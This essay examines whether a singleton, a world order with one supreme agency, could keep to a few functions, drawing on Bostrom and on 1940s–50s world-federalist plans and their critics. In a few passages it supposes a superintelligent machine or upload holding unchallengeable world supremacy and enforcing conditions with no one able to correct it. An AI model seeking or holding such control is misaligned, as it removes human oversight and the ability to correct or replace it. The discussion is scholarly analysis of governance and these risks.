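# Minimal Singletons and How Little Global Control a Singleton Needs

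## What a singleton is and what would make one minimal

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was using the term in discussions of humanity's future by the late 1990s, borrowed it from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. The present world is not a singleton, because it has close to two hundred sovereign states and no body that can overrule the strongest of them. An order like this, with several independent powers at the top, is called multipolar.

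Singletons are of interest because some large dangers seem to come from the multipolar arrangement itself. If several powers are racing to build ever more destructive weapons, none of them can safely stop alone, and nobody can stop them all. A singleton could end the race, but it could also go bad with no outside power left to correct it. The words "single highest authority" also suggest a world state that runs everyone's life. These concerns motivate the idea of a minimal singleton, which exercises only a few functions and leaves everything else to the governments, markets and communities beneath it. A function here is a kind of outcome the singleton is responsible for securing, such as the prevention of nuclear war.

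### Bostrom's definitions

In *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, a message to an internet mailing list, Bostrom (1998) wrote that he was still looking for a really good definition of a singleton. He was sure that a singleton did not require a single mind, since it could contain many independent human ones. It had more to do with efficiency on a global scale, which would be incompatible with a wasteful race to colonise space. He left open what goals this efficiency should serve, but one he could imagine was letting people pursue their own goals free of coercion, so his early concept already allowed for a permissive singleton.

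*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a short note published in *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* in 2006, gives the fullest definition. It describes a single agency at the highest level that would have two powers. The agency could fend off any threat, from inside or outside, to its own existence and supremacy, where supremacy means that no other agent can threaten or overrule it. It could also exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

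*Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), a book on machines that far exceed human intelligence, drops taxes and territory from the definition. It keeps the single agency at the global level, but describes a singleton's defining characteristic as "some form of agency that can solve all major global coordination problems". A coordination problem is, roughly, a situation in which everyone would gain from acting together but each party has reason to go its own way.

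To see why the difference matters, imagine a world body whose only task is to prevent nuclear war. It holds the only nuclear weapons, inspects every reactor, and can defeat any state that tries to build a bomb. It levies no taxes (its members pay a subscription) and has no say over borders. By the 2006 definition, this body has secured its supremacy, at least against nuclear challengers, but seems to lack control over the major features of its domain. If so, the most limited bodies we might call singletons are not singletons, and the phrase "minimal singleton" is close to a contradiction.

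Under the 2014 definition the missing tax office does not matter, because the body only needs the ability to solve all the major coordination problems and does not have to use it. A body that could also end overfishing or settle a scramble for the asteroids, but leaves those matters alone, still counts. A body whose power was limited to nuclear affairs, so that it could do nothing about a race to build some other terrible weapon, would not.

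The conflict is minor on a fair reading of the 2006 note. The two powers in that note are also abilities, so an agency that could tax but never does would meet the definition as written. Bostrom introduces them with the words "among its powers would be", which may be more a description than a strict test. The same note mentions a machine that only enforces certain background conditions, which he probably would not have included if he thought his definition ruled it out. It also already contains the 2014 idea, since he writes that the one essential property all singletons share is the ability to solve global coordination problems. He seems to have changed his emphasis between 2006 and 2014 but not his view.

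The phrase "effective control" can be read in two ways. If control over taxation means only that the agency could impose taxes if it chose, then any agency strong enough to defeat every challenger has it almost automatically, and requiring power over major features adds little to requiring supremacy. If it means actually running a working system of tax and land law, then the nuclear body is not a singleton, and neither is any other agency that keeps to a few tasks. The weaker reading fits more of what Bostrom says elsewhere. In 2004, for instance, he counted a global regime that could enforce basic laws for its members as a kind of singleton, and in a note in *Superintelligence* he allows for one that strictly limits its own exercise of power.

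In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for the book's reading group on the forum LessWrong, Sebastian Hagen made the same distinction. He described a singleton as an entity that has attained ultimate power in society and keeps it, and added that how much of that power it uses is a separate matter. On this understanding, a minimal singleton could do much more than it does.

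### From world republic to moral code

Bostrom's examples of singletons include both a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship, because the concept concerns how many agencies there are at the top, not whether they are just. A superintelligent machine would be a singleton if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So would an "upload", a human mind transferred to a computer, that made itself superintelligent and dominated the world. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, adds a stable alliance of leading powers, perhaps the example closest to existing politics.

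For Bostrom, even a moral code with no government behind it could be a singleton. Such a code might tell its followers to treat each other better than outsiders. Once enough agents accept it and can check who complies, outsiders start to lose by staying out. They then have a selfish reason to join, whatever they think of the code's content, and it may spread until everyone follows it. The code then enforces itself. Bostrom counts it as a singleton if it is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society. He says much the same of a future in which all advanced cultures converge on the same basic values. The values and those who hold them would together be an "agency" in his broad sense.

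According to the entry on singletons on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, humanity is a singleton if it behaves roughly like one coherent agent. By this standard, a code could make humanity a singleton even though nobody in particular decides anything. Whether it does depends on how much it regulates. A code that only forbade violence would leave people free to race one another for every unclaimed resource in the solar system, and it is doubtful that such a population would be behaving like a coherent agent.

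The concept of a singleton is broader than that of a world government, since a machine, an alliance or a code could fill the role without ministries or elections. It is narrower in one respect, because a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach of it. Bostrom notes that many singletons could coexist in the universe, provided they were too far apart to affect one another.

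### What a coordination problem is

All these cases share the ability to solve coordination problems. Two nuclear rivals, for example, face such a problem when each can either disarm or keep its weapons. In this example, with invented payoffs, each side gets 3 if both disarm and 1 if both keep their weapons. If only one disarms, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each side does better by keeping its weapons whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival disarms and 1 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't. So both keep their weapons and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by disarming.

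An outside enforcer can make disarming the better choice for both states by imposing a penalty greater than 1 on any state that keeps its weapons. If its inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed 2. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes such obstacles to enforcement. Inspection costs money, the inspectors may be spies, and punishment may come too late, because a successful cheat could gain such an advantage that it no longer cares how the others respond. Bargaining can also fail even where nobody would cheat. For example, two people who could make a dollar together will make nothing if each insists on sixty cents.

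In the 2006 note, Bostrom named four coordination problems that may have no solution while many independent agencies share the top level. Powers may enter arms races with weapons that could cause enormous destruction or even extinction, and such races are costly even when no war follows. They may race to colonise space and burn up resources that belong to nobody yet, as the economist Robin Hanson's model predicts they will without a singleton. A single state, group or person may gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or to take an enormous share of the world's resources. Evolutionary competition may also favour forms of life that crowd out what people value, a worry that would be especially strong for minds that can copy themselves.

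The case of the runaway leader fits a little oddly with the other examples, because on its face one party wins. Bostrom thinks a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. Among the gains from global cooperation in a world of advanced machine intelligence, *Superintelligence* also includes protection for digital minds against abuse and a guaranteed standard of living, which Bostrom thinks would require some form of population control. Readers who count these among "all major global coordination problems" will picture a singleton with a much larger role than readers who are thinking only of arms races will.

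### Few functions, little interference, little capability

People who call a singleton minimal may mean that it has few functions, and so a small scope (the range of matters on which it acts), or that it interferes so little in daily life that most people could forget it exists most of the time. A singleton can be minimal in one sense but not the other. An agency whose sole function was to stop anyone from making an engineered plague might have to watch every laboratory on Earth, and perhaps every garage. An agency with half a dozen functions, such as deflecting asteroids, allotting satellite orbits and guarding the ozone layer, might go unnoticed for years. LessWrong's *Singleton*, the forum's reference entry on the term, is compatible with both senses in its statement that a singleton need not micromanage and could allow diverse forms of organisation within strict limits. A few very strict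 limits may restrict people more than many mild ones.

"Minimal" may instead mean that the singleton has little capability, so it could do little even if it chose to, whatever its mandate says. Another commenter in the 2014 reading group, diegocaleiro, proposed something close to this, a singleton that could check sudden changes in the course of evolution and do nothing else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a singleton so limited would not be very important on his view of the future, and that he was not even sure what it would mean. His puzzlement is understandable, because an agency that can do only one thing is vulnerable to any rival that is good at something else, and it stops being a singleton once a rival can overrule it.

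Bostrom argues that a patient singleton, alert to the risks of extinction, could steer humanity safely into the far future with no more technology than people already have, as long as it faced no intelligent opposition. He even suggests that the necessary technology may have existed as early as the Stone Age. Because of the condition about opposition, a singleton can be weak by the standards of a later century but not compared with the other agents of its own time. An agency cannot enforce treaties that its strongest members can defy, so Bostrom concludes that one able to enforce treaties on the vital security interests of rival states "would in effect need to constitute a singleton".

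The concept of a singleton therefore mostly rules out having little capability, at least compared with potential challengers. It remains an open question whether an agency that nobody can overrule could keep to a few functions and interfere little in people's lives while performing them.

On one view, a singleton needs only a few functions. An agency that blocked existential threats (those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) and the rise of rival powers could leave governments, markets and ways of life as varied as people want. On a second view, a limited authority must expand, because it cannot reliably perform even those few functions without entailed powers, the further powers that each function requires, and these involve extensive control over industry, science and politics. A third view is that there should be no single highest authority at all, however few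 its functions, because nobody could correct or replace it if it went wrong.

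## The case that a few global functions are enough

In the 1940s and 1950s, American lawyers and officials argued for a world authority with very few functions. They wanted to abolish war and hoped that governments would accept an authority that did nothing else. Half a century later, Bostrom took up a similar idea while thinking about a far future of copied minds and superhuman machines. The best case for a minimal singleton uses arguments from both the lawyers and officials and Bostrom.

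### Bostrom and late intervention

Bostrom's 2004 paper on human evolution describes futures in which competition slowly removes everything people value. In one, some uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules that they hire. These uploads may work more efficiently than those that do their own thinking, and in time they may crowd the others out, until perhaps nothing conscious is left. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could prevent this, because a country that protected its slower and happier citizens would fall behind countries that did not.

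Protecting valuable kinds of mind may not require a very intrusive government. Bostrom rejects stopping dangerous kinds from ever arising as a main strategy, because nobody can fully predict the effects of growth, learning and enhancement. A society that wanted to be certain might have to ban individual experiment and social reorganisation altogether, and he calls such a world "fossilized". He would rather change the incentives, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising the kinds of mind worth keeping. Most other kinds would be harmless or even useful, so a singleton would only have to act against those that left less room for the valuable ones.

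He writes that a singleton could be "a rather minimalist structure" that hardly disrupts its inhabitants' lives. It need not prohibit novelty, because it could still step in later to protect its constitution if some development turned out badly.

The idea that a singleton could have a small scope depends on its supremacy. In a multipolar world, a power that waits to see how a rival's experiment turns out may find that the rival has become too strong to stop, so it has a reason to forbid or sabotage the experiment early, on mere suspicion. A singleton has no such rival and loses much less by waiting. So the more capable it is, the fewer things it has to prohibit in advance.

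Waiting works only if the singleton notices trouble while it can still stop it. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less. If a thousand copies of some aggressive mind doubled every day, there would be about a million after ten days and a billion after twenty, so a monthly review would come too late. Bostrom seems to see the problem, because in the same section he suggests an outright ban on creating the most dangerous types of agent, and he requires a stable global regime to regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution could arise.

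That requirement is in tension with the minimalist structure, but the two are compatible if the singleton leaves experiments alone by default and intervenes early only when waiting would leave it unable to act at all. How minimal such a singleton is depends on how many experiments require early intervention, and Bostrom gives no estimate.

### Why a machine might stay small

In a 2006 note, Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that could act as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", guaranteeing security or performing a few other minimal tasks of government while making itself almost undetectable in everyday life. It might even deliberately increase the diversity within its domain if that helped it achieve its goals.

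Bostrom also warns against assuming that a singleton would behave like a large human bureaucracy, which tends to be rigid and inefficient, to micromanage and to expand its own powers. The tendency to expand matters most here, because people who doubt that an authority could stay small are usually thinking of offices run by humans, who gain pay and rank when the office grows. A machine need not have those motives. But Bostrom claims only that some singletons would lack these faults. He grants that others would have them, and he gives no reason to expect the better kind.

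The self-limiting singleton of *Superintelligence* might, for example, only make sure that everyone respects certain international treaty rules or certain libertarian principles. A treaty could be a short list of banned weapons, but libertarian principles cover theft, fraud and broken contracts, so a singleton that enforced them would have some responsibility for almost every commercial dispute on Earth, even if local courts did most of the work. In both cases the singleton sets its own limits, and no outsider could enforce them.

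### The limited world federalists

World federalists want a federation above the existing states, with its own laws and the means to enforce them. *A History of Global Governance* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) describes the plan that the New York lawyer Grenville Clark proposed in 1944, while the great powers were designing the United Nations. Clark wanted a world congress with narrowly limited jurisdiction over keeping the peace, and a court whose rulings on disputes between countries would be final. States would keep all their other powers.

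In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Clark helped bring together 48 educators, lawyers, journalists and business leaders in Dublin, New Hampshire. They called for a world federal government with "limited but definite and adequate powers to prevent war", which would control atomic bombs and other major weapons and run a world inspection and police force. A 1949 resolution in the US House of Representatives, with 111 co-sponsors, called for the United Nations to develop into a federation with "definite and limited powers adequate to preserve peace and prevent aggression". It was a concurrent resolution, which expresses an opinion of Congress but does not make law.

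Under both formulas, the powers are supposed to be limited but adequate, and much of the dispute over minimal singletons is about whether one authority's powers can be both. Clark put adequacy first. According to the Global Governance Forum's short profile *Grenville Clark*, he was dissatisfied with the UN Charter because its framers had not given the organisation enough power to prevent war. He wanted much more international power than existed, but only for that purpose.

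The narrowest version came from Thomas Finletter, a former adviser to the US Secretary of State who had just chaired a presidential commission on air power. In *World Government*, a lecture at Dartmouth College, Finletter (1948) distinguished "full" world government, with powers over trade, migration and ordinary crime, from a limited kind that would deal only with armaments and aggression. He thought that only theorists with no sense of political reality believed in the full kind, though malicious people used it as a straw man. The world authority he proposed would have had even less power than the United States federal government had in 1787, though he conceded that the federal government had since become nearly a full government.

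Finletter wanted a treaty under which, from a set date, no nation would keep more arms than it needed for domestic peace. The United Nations would have a force stronger than that of any nation or likely combination of nations, and no country would have a veto. An international court would apply the law directly to individuals. If somebody in New Mexico were making atomic bombs, the United Nations would arrest him and put him on trial. This matters because police can arrest a person, whereas trying to punish a state may start the war that the authority exists to prevent.

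He thought the matter urgent because his commission had concluded that the United States could not safely assume that other nations would lack atomic bombs in quantity after the start of 1953. The commission had also found that other countries were studying biological weapons, which he thought comparable in destructive power. He believed neither side could win the next great war.

Finletter's minimalism was a judgement about what governments would accept, not a claim that a wider authority would be wrong. He called control over migration and tariffs "hopeless at this time" but thought the world might evolve towards it. He was gloomy even about winning acceptance for a minimal authority, since he thought the chief obstacle was the United States. His support for the view that few functions are enough is therefore limited to stopping war between states. He did not ask whether the world faced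 other irreversible dangers.

Other federalists wanted more from the start. The World Federalist Movement's *Montreux Declaration* (1947) proposed a government that would own atomic development and any other scientific discovery capable of mass destruction, and raise its own revenue directly. It would also have such powers "as relate to the world affairs", a phrase that sets no obvious limit.

### Clark and Sohn's detailed plan

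In 1958 Clark and Louis Sohn, a professor at Harvard Law School, published *World Peace Through World Law*, which rewrote the UN Charter article by article. The historian Joseph Baratta, in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, calls it a minimalist plan, in contrast to the world constitution that a group of academics in Chicago had drafted in pursuit of justice as well as peace. The plan would eliminate all national military forces in steps over ten years, leaving a World Peace Force as the only armed body. An executive council without a veto would replace the Security Council and carry out laws made by a popularly elected General Assembly.

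Clark and Sohn's plan to abolish war required many institutions. Disarmed states would still quarrel, so the plan included a board of five mediators and a World Equity Tribunal of fifteen members, elected for life, to handle political disputes that did not suit an ordinary court. The tribunal's recommendations would bind the parties if four-fifths of the Assembly accepted them, and the Peace Force could impose them as a last resort. Bingham's (1959) review, *World Peace Through World Law by Grenville Clark and Louis B. Sohn*, also mentions annexes containing a bill of rights and a World Development Authority. Development is not ordinarily a security function, so the plan is minimal only in comparison with the more ambitious constitutions of its day.

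Lopez-Claros and colleagues report that Clark and Sohn wanted to leave matters to nations where possible, to protect diversity and local preferences. Finletter did not offer this principled reason for a small scope. However, Baratta also notes that Clark and Sohn made the Charter easier to amend so that the authority's powers could grow. They defended a narrow beginning without promising that the authority would stay narrow.

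Rival powers once found much of this programme negotiable. In September 1961 American and Soviet negotiators produced the McCloy–Zorin agreement, a joint statement on how disarmament talks should proceed. It provided for staged disarmament, inspections free of any veto and a UN peace force. Baratta blames its failure on national insecurity and the crises that followed. No government has been subject to such an authority, so the evidence that a narrow one would work consists of designs and arguments.

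### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets the case out in premises, but they need something like the following:

1. Only some failures of global coordination are irreversible.
2. A few powers are enough to block those failures.
3. The governments, markets and communities beneath the singleton can correct the other failures.
4. A singleton can hold overwhelming capability without using it for anything else.

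If all of this is true, a singleton with few functions is enough, and wider control would add interference for little gain.

A tariff war makes countries poorer, but they can end it and recover. They may not recover from a nuclear or biological war, because it could kill the people who would have to rebuild. The races Bostrom fears, to colonise space and to replace conscious minds with more efficient ones, could also close off options permanently. Smaller losses, such as the extinction of a fish species or the death of a language, are irreversible too. So the premise has to concern losses that are both irreversible and large enough to ruin humanity's prospects, and people will disagree about which those are.

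The claim that a few powers can block these disasters is most convincing for war between states. Armies are large and hard to hide, and Finletter called for little more than a treaty, a dominant force and a court. But his lecture also raised a harder case, warning that enemy agents could plant biological weapons in city subways or among crops and herds. A world army gives little protection against a few people carrying a pathogen, and a body that wanted to stop them would need some way to find out what they were doing. Slow evolutionary change is a harder case still. Bostrom's suggested tools for it include special tax codes, subsidies and restrictions on what some kinds of agent may own, which together look rather like an economic policy.

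Bostrom's account of what a bad singleton would destroy also helps support the claim about correction from below. When a state adopts a ruinous economic system today, other states may overtake it, some of its people may leave, new techniques may arrive from abroad, and more successful societies may inspire reformers. A singleton that kept to its few functions would leave most of these processes in place.

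A minimal singleton that prevented war would remove at least one way of correcting a terrible regime, because other states could no longer invade or intervene to topple it. Finletter's treaty would let each government keep the arms it needed for domestic order, so a tyrant would still have his police, but his neighbours would have no armies to use against him. Correction from below also works badly when every society makes the same mistake, because there is no better example to copy.

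The claim about unused capability has some support from ordinary politics. Many democratic governments have armies that could crush any opponent at home, but they rarely use them that way. Baratta expects the Clark–Sohn authority to use force no more often than democratic states do. But a government that misuses its army today still has to consider how foreign powers will respond, and its citizens may have somewhere to flee. A singleton's subjects would have no outside help or refuge. This is why Bostrom compares a singleton to putting all one's eggs in one basket.

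The argument would be weakened most if this last claim were false. The claim about a few powers is probably easier to attack, but its failure would do less damage. If blocking engineered plagues takes more powers than the federalists supposed, the singleton becomes larger and more annoying, but people could still reasonably prefer it to the plagues. If some problem can't be corrected from below, the singleton could take on another function, and by assumption the world would still be in a condition to benefit. But if a singleton turned its capability to its own ends, nobody could reverse the mistake, so it would itself be one of the irreversible disasters it was supposed to prevent. It could also shut down correction from below whenever it liked. And late intervention, Bostrom's reason for permitting experiments at all, means keeping a great capability in reserve.

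Clark and Sohn relied on an elected assembly and courts to prevent misuse of the reserve. Bostrom allows for a democratic singleton, but his most minimal examples depend on the singleton's character, and he warns that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. Nobody has tested either safeguard on an authority that no outsider could resist.

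## The case that a world authority limited to security cannot last

Some of the sharpest critics of the limited federalists in the 1940s also wanted a world government. They thought Clark, Finletter and their allies were asking for too little, and that an authority that only prevented war would be unjust or short-lived. Baratta, in *The Politics of World Federation*, calls Clark's position minimalism and his critics' position maximalism.

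The leading maximalists belonged to the Committee to Frame a World Constitution, which scholars at the University of Chicago began planning in September 1945, a few weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. Its secretary, Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, was a literary scholar who had left Italy in 1931 after refusing the Fascist oath. Mortimer Adler taught the philosophy of law, and Rexford Tugwell was an economist who had worked in Franklin Roosevelt's government and then governed Puerto Rico. Adler, Borgese and Tugwell (2007) explained their objections to a limited authority in *The Making of World Government*, the transcript of a discussion on the university's radio programme, the *Round Table*, on 10 November 1946.

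### A negative aim

Adler allowed that a government whose only task was to prevent war might come into being, but he thought it could not survive for long "with so negative an aim". He saw peace as essentially justice and well-being, not just the absence of war. Tugwell came closer to explaining how such a government would fail. He believed that technology had made people realise that only faulty organisation kept them from a far better life, and that no world constitution could be permanent unless it gave their hope for that life an outlet.

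An authority with a negative aim, such as preventing war, could also lose support by succeeding. People would in time forget what war was like, but they would still have to accept the authority's inspections and pay for it every year. Parents lose interest in vaccinating against a disease they have never seen for much the same reason.

According to Baratta, Clark answered that amendments could add powers once the federation had proved trustworthy. Clark thereby conceded much of Adler's point, because an authority that keeps its support by taking on new work, as the United States federal government did, may last but doesn't stay minimal.

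A limited authority can therefore fail to last either by collapsing or by outgrowing its limits. Adler predicted collapse. The socialist writer Hal Draper (1949), in *World Government: Road to Lasting Peace?*, predicted that any world government would have to take more and more control of national economies. He did not try to prove this, but he quoted Chester Bowles, a prominent federalist, who granted that peace would deprive the American economy of the stimulus of arms spending and that the country would then have to show it could avoid a slump. If it couldn't, an authority that had abolished the arms industry would find it hard to argue that unemployment was outside its remit.

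### Two centuries on the Rhine

Existing narrow organisations make Adler's prediction seem less plausible. The Congress of Vienna created the Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine in 1815, and the commission describes itself in its brochure as the oldest intergovernmental institution still in existence (CCNR 2023).

The Rhine commission's original purpose was mostly negative, to stop the states along the river from obstructing shipping with tolls, discrimination and neglect of the channel. Klemann (2013), in *The Central Commission for the Navigation on the Rhine, 1815-1914*, mentions that a treaty of 1804 had replaced 32 tolls between the Swiss and Dutch borders with a single tax. The powers at Vienna feared that local rulers would bring such obstacles back. Probably few people were ever enthusiastic about preventing river tolls, yet the commission has lasted two hundred years.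 Adler's claim is therefore false as a general claim about organisations.

However, according to CCNR's *History*, a treaty of 1868 extended the commission's competence to everything that affected the "prosperity" of navigation on the Rhine. It came to deal with boatmen's licences and dangerous cargoes, and in the twentieth century with boatmen's working conditions and social security. *The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine* (Woehrling 2013), a speech by a former secretary general, describes this growth as gentle and discreet. Adler could reply that the commission lasted because it found positive things to do. That is fair, but its new tasks all concerned shipping, and it never became a government.

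It also had very little power. According to Klemann, France, with Prussian support, proposed at Vienna that the commission have strong authority and decide by majority. The smaller states refused to give up so much sovereignty, so the commission met for one month a year and had no permanent office. For its first sixteen years its members could not agree on a treaty, partly because Dutch diplomats claimed that freedom of navigation "to the sea" did not mean *into* the sea. Chambas (2022) describes the early commission as mostly a place for states to communicate, and Woehrling adds that the states settled their serious political quarrels elsewhere.

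Because so little depended on the commission, members could leave without destroying it. It survived two world wars between its members, which nobody had expected it to prevent. France left after losing the war of 1870–71 and came back in 1919. Germany and Italy withdrew in 1936, though German officials kept helping to revise the river regulations. The secretariat stopped work in 1940, the commission met again in November 1945, and a German delegation returned in 1950.

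An authority charged with preventing war could not survive by letting members leave, because a state that left would presumably want to rearm. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, has lasted with a narrow remit, but it has never had to defeat a member that defied it. Such organisations have not had to hold supremacy. Their history shows that an institution with few functions can last, but it is little evidence about one that also has overwhelming force.

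### Police without justice

Borgese objected more harshly than Adler, saying that a limited world government would be a world police state, with police "but without justice or law".

The charge about law is the weaker of the two. We usually call a country a police state when its police answer to no court, but Finletter's police would have answered to one.

The charge about justice is more serious. The committee later wrote into the preamble of its constitution that peace and justice "stand or fall together". This could mean that peace without justice is not worth having, or that injustice causes wars, so nobody can prevent war while leaving injustice alone. Borgese held both views, and said on the radio in support of the second that war could not be abolished without "an adequate amount of justice". If he was right, then justice is an entailed power of even the most modest security function,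 and a minimal singleton is impossible.

I doubt that the causal claim is true in this strong form. Empires have kept the peace among peoples they treated very badly, sometimes for generations, because no subject people could hope to win a war. Finletter's United Nations could presumably have done the same, but this kind of peace requires a lot of policing. His example was the fighting on Greece's northern border, where the world court would find out who was crossing illegally and the United Nations would arrest them. His account doesn't require the court to consider whether the intruders had a just cause. In 1946 much of Asia and Africa was still under colonial rule, and a treaty that let each government keep the arms it needed for domestic peace might well have helped the colonial powers keep their colonies.

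Clark and Sohn's proposed World Equity Tribunal gave minimalists a partial reply to this argument. It would have heard political grievances without giving the authority a general duty to make the world just. No one knows how often its answers would have satisfied the parties, so it is unclear whether a hearing would be enough.

### Whose fears count

Adler argued separately against proposals to give a world government control of atomic bombs but leave nations their armies, navies and air forces. He said diplomats, foreign offices and foreign policies would come with the generals, and the world would be back where it was under the United Nations.

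His argument about armies is a good one against an authority that controlled only nuclear weapons. Such an authority could destroy a city but would have no sensible way to stop a column of tanks, and two states fighting a conventional war would have good reason to start building bombs in secret. The argument doesn't apply to Clark and Finletter, who also wanted national armies cut to police forces.

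Adler went further and argued that states would have to give up diplomacy as well as arms. This seems wrong. Disarmed states would still need to negotiate over fisheries and tariffs. American states bargain with one another over rivers and roads, and nobody expects them to go to war. Diplomacy would threaten a world authority if states used it to organise a joint refusal to pay or a joint rearmament. The authority could guard against both with its own revenue and a large military lead, while still allowing diplomacy.

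Borgese argued that banning only atomic weapons would be unfair. In 1946 only the United States had them, and he thought that fear of them was also confined to Americans. Most other nations were exposed to destruction of every kind. A ban on atomic weapons alone would therefore protect Americans, who already felt safe from everything else, and "the bulk of mankind" could not be expected to care much about it.

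Finletter's plan also escapes this objection because it covered all armaments, and the American monopoly ended in 1949. But the general point still holds, because whoever draws up a short list of functions is likely to list the things that frighten them. A parent whose children may die of malaria could see a world authority that guards only against engineered plagues much as Borgese saw the atomic ban. The minimalist can answer that human extinction would be bad for everyone, including that parent. This answer works less well for the items on the list that fall short of extinction.

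### What the committee wanted instead

Tugwell quoted a friend who thought that world government could not do without commerce, citizenship and currency. He agreed, and thought there might be other essentials, such as incentives to production in poorer regions. By commerce he meant trade that the federal government managed in the interests of the world's people, rather than free trade, so that poor regions could catch up with richer ones. Regions could restrict immigration for a time, but the committee agreed that they should judge applicants as individuals and never by race or nationality. All three speakers wanted a bill of rights. Borgese said that unless the government had to put one into effect, most people would see only "handcuffs with eyewash", because they would give up their weapons and get kind words in return.

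The committee published its constitution in March 1948, after more than two years' work. *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) turned these ideas into nineteen areas of federal jurisdiction. The world government would lay taxes, issue money and control credit. It would regulate commerce that affected the federal interest, supervise migration laws, and make final decisions on borders and new states. A Planning Agency of 21 members would judge whether schemes for developing resources were socially useful. The government would take over business monopolies that spanned several countries and pay a fair price for them. The states would keep any powers that the constitution did not delegate, as in the United States, but it is hard to think of many important ones that would have been free of federal involvement.

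The draft also contains elements of Borgese's police state. A Chamber of Guardians, made up of the President and six elected members, would have exclusive control of the armed forces. Its technical and strategic decisions would be final, and it could keep them secret. It could also propose a state of emergency, and if two-thirds of both the legislature and the high court approved, the government could suspend freedom of speech and assembly for renewable periods of up to six months. I think this shows that a world government needs coercive power whether or not it also runs a currency, and that extra functions do not make that power any less dangerous.

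The draft's checks, such as elections, courts and a Tribune of the People to defend individuals and minorities against the government, might make a world authority less dangerous. A security-only authority could have all of these, as well as a bill of rights that only limits what the authority itself may do. But a bill that obliged it to secure everyone's rights everywhere, as Borgese wanted, would take it beyond security, because it would have to intervene in every country that violated them. According to Draper, the largest American federalist group, the United World Federalists, refused to propose enforcing a world bill of rights because it would have kept the Soviet Union out.

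Tugwell thought a maximal world government would be easier to get than a minimal one, because it was what people wanted most. The limited evidence suggests otherwise. The 1949 resolution for limited powers won some backing in Congress, while the Chicago draft never seems to have come that close to any government's policy. Baratta reports that nearly all federalists today are maximalists, but this describes only the people who stayed in the movement. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr doubted that any constitution could create the sense of community a world government would depend on, which would be a problem for both minimalists and maximalists.

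### If the authority needed nobody's support

The Chicago arguments conflate the legitimacy of a security-only authority, meaning whether people would have good reason to accept it, with its stability, meaning whether it would stay in power. The two are connected for a government made of human beings, because it needs taxpayers, recruits and officials who are willing to obey. Adler and Tugwell relied on that connection when they argued that a negative aim would be fatal.

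The argument from a negative aim might not hold for a machine of the kind Bostrom describes, which enforces a few background conditions by itself. If the machine ran its own inspections and weapons, it could keep preventing war for centuries after everybody had become bored with peace. The argument would then apply only before the machine was in place, or if voters could still amend the machine.

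Injustice would still make such a machine's job harder, because aggrieved people would go on plotting. It could defeat them, but it would have to watch more people and step in more often, so it would interfere a great deal even though security was still its only function. Adler's worry about armies would matter less if the machine were far enough ahead of every general, unless the states could build machines of their own.

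Borgese's complaints about fairness still apply in full, since they never depended on the authority falling. They may even become more pressing. A human government that ignores its subjects' grievances runs some risk of losing power, which gives it a reason to listen. A machine that needs no support would have no such reason unless its designers had given it one.

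## The case against any single highest authority

Clark and his critics in Chicago disagreed about how much a world authority should do, but both wanted one. Other writers think no agency should hold supremacy over the whole world, however few its functions. Bostrom does not share this view, and he thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. But he also lists the disadvantages one would have, and opponents can start from that list.

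### Life without rivals

For Bostrom, the main drawback is that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to correct it. A contributor to Econlib (2005), an economics website, explained how free neighbours wear down even a strong dictatorship. A totalitarian state survives its founder only if it can find successors who still believe in the system. Future leaders who see the outside world may lose their faith, but if the state isolates them, it falls dangerously behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma, because no free countries would exist to tempt its future leaders or overtake it. The writer concluded that any movement towards world government was the great political danger.

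The libertarian Cato Institute objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Emigration is a useful check because a family can leave without persuading a majority of its neighbours.

Similar fears led Immanuel Kant, in the eighteenth century, to stop short of recommending a world state and settle for a confederation of sovereign trading states, as Craig (2008) recounts in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*. Craig answers partly with an argument from the political scientist Daniel Deudney. Governments often justify becoming more repressive by pointing to foreign enemies, and a world government would have none, so it would lack the usual excuse for conscription, martial law and heavy taxes.

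This is less reassuring for a singleton whose main function is security. Its officials could use secret laboratories as an excuse, much as governments now use foreign spies. They might also be right about the laboratories, which would make the excuse more persuasive.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies so that they could still learn from one another. That would help with the societies' own mistakes, but not with a bad rule that the singleton imposed on all of them.

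Limiting a global authority's functions does not entirely remove the danger of tyranny. The economist James Yunker, in *New Thinking on an Old Dream* (2015), defends a limited world government that any nation may leave and in which nations keep their own armed forces. Such a government could not easily become a tyranny, but it also could not easily stop a powerful member from starting a war, so it would not be a singleton. People who fear tyranny above everything else therefore have a reason to reject any supreme authority, even one with few functions.

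Setting up a singleton could be dangerous too. Bostrom warns against trying to create one by force while other powers can still resist. According to Craig, the philosopher Bertrand Russell once argued that because the great powers would not disarm, only war on the Soviet Union could bring about a world government in time. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent a singleton could also do harm in some situations.

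### Niebuhr on government and community

The theologian Niebuhr worried less about what a world government would do than about what would support it. Niebuhr (1942) divided the planners of the post-war world into idealists, who wanted a single global government, and realists, who doubted that it was possible. Lovin's *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal* explains how Niebuhr developed the realists' doubt in "The Myth of World Government", a magazine essay of March 1946.

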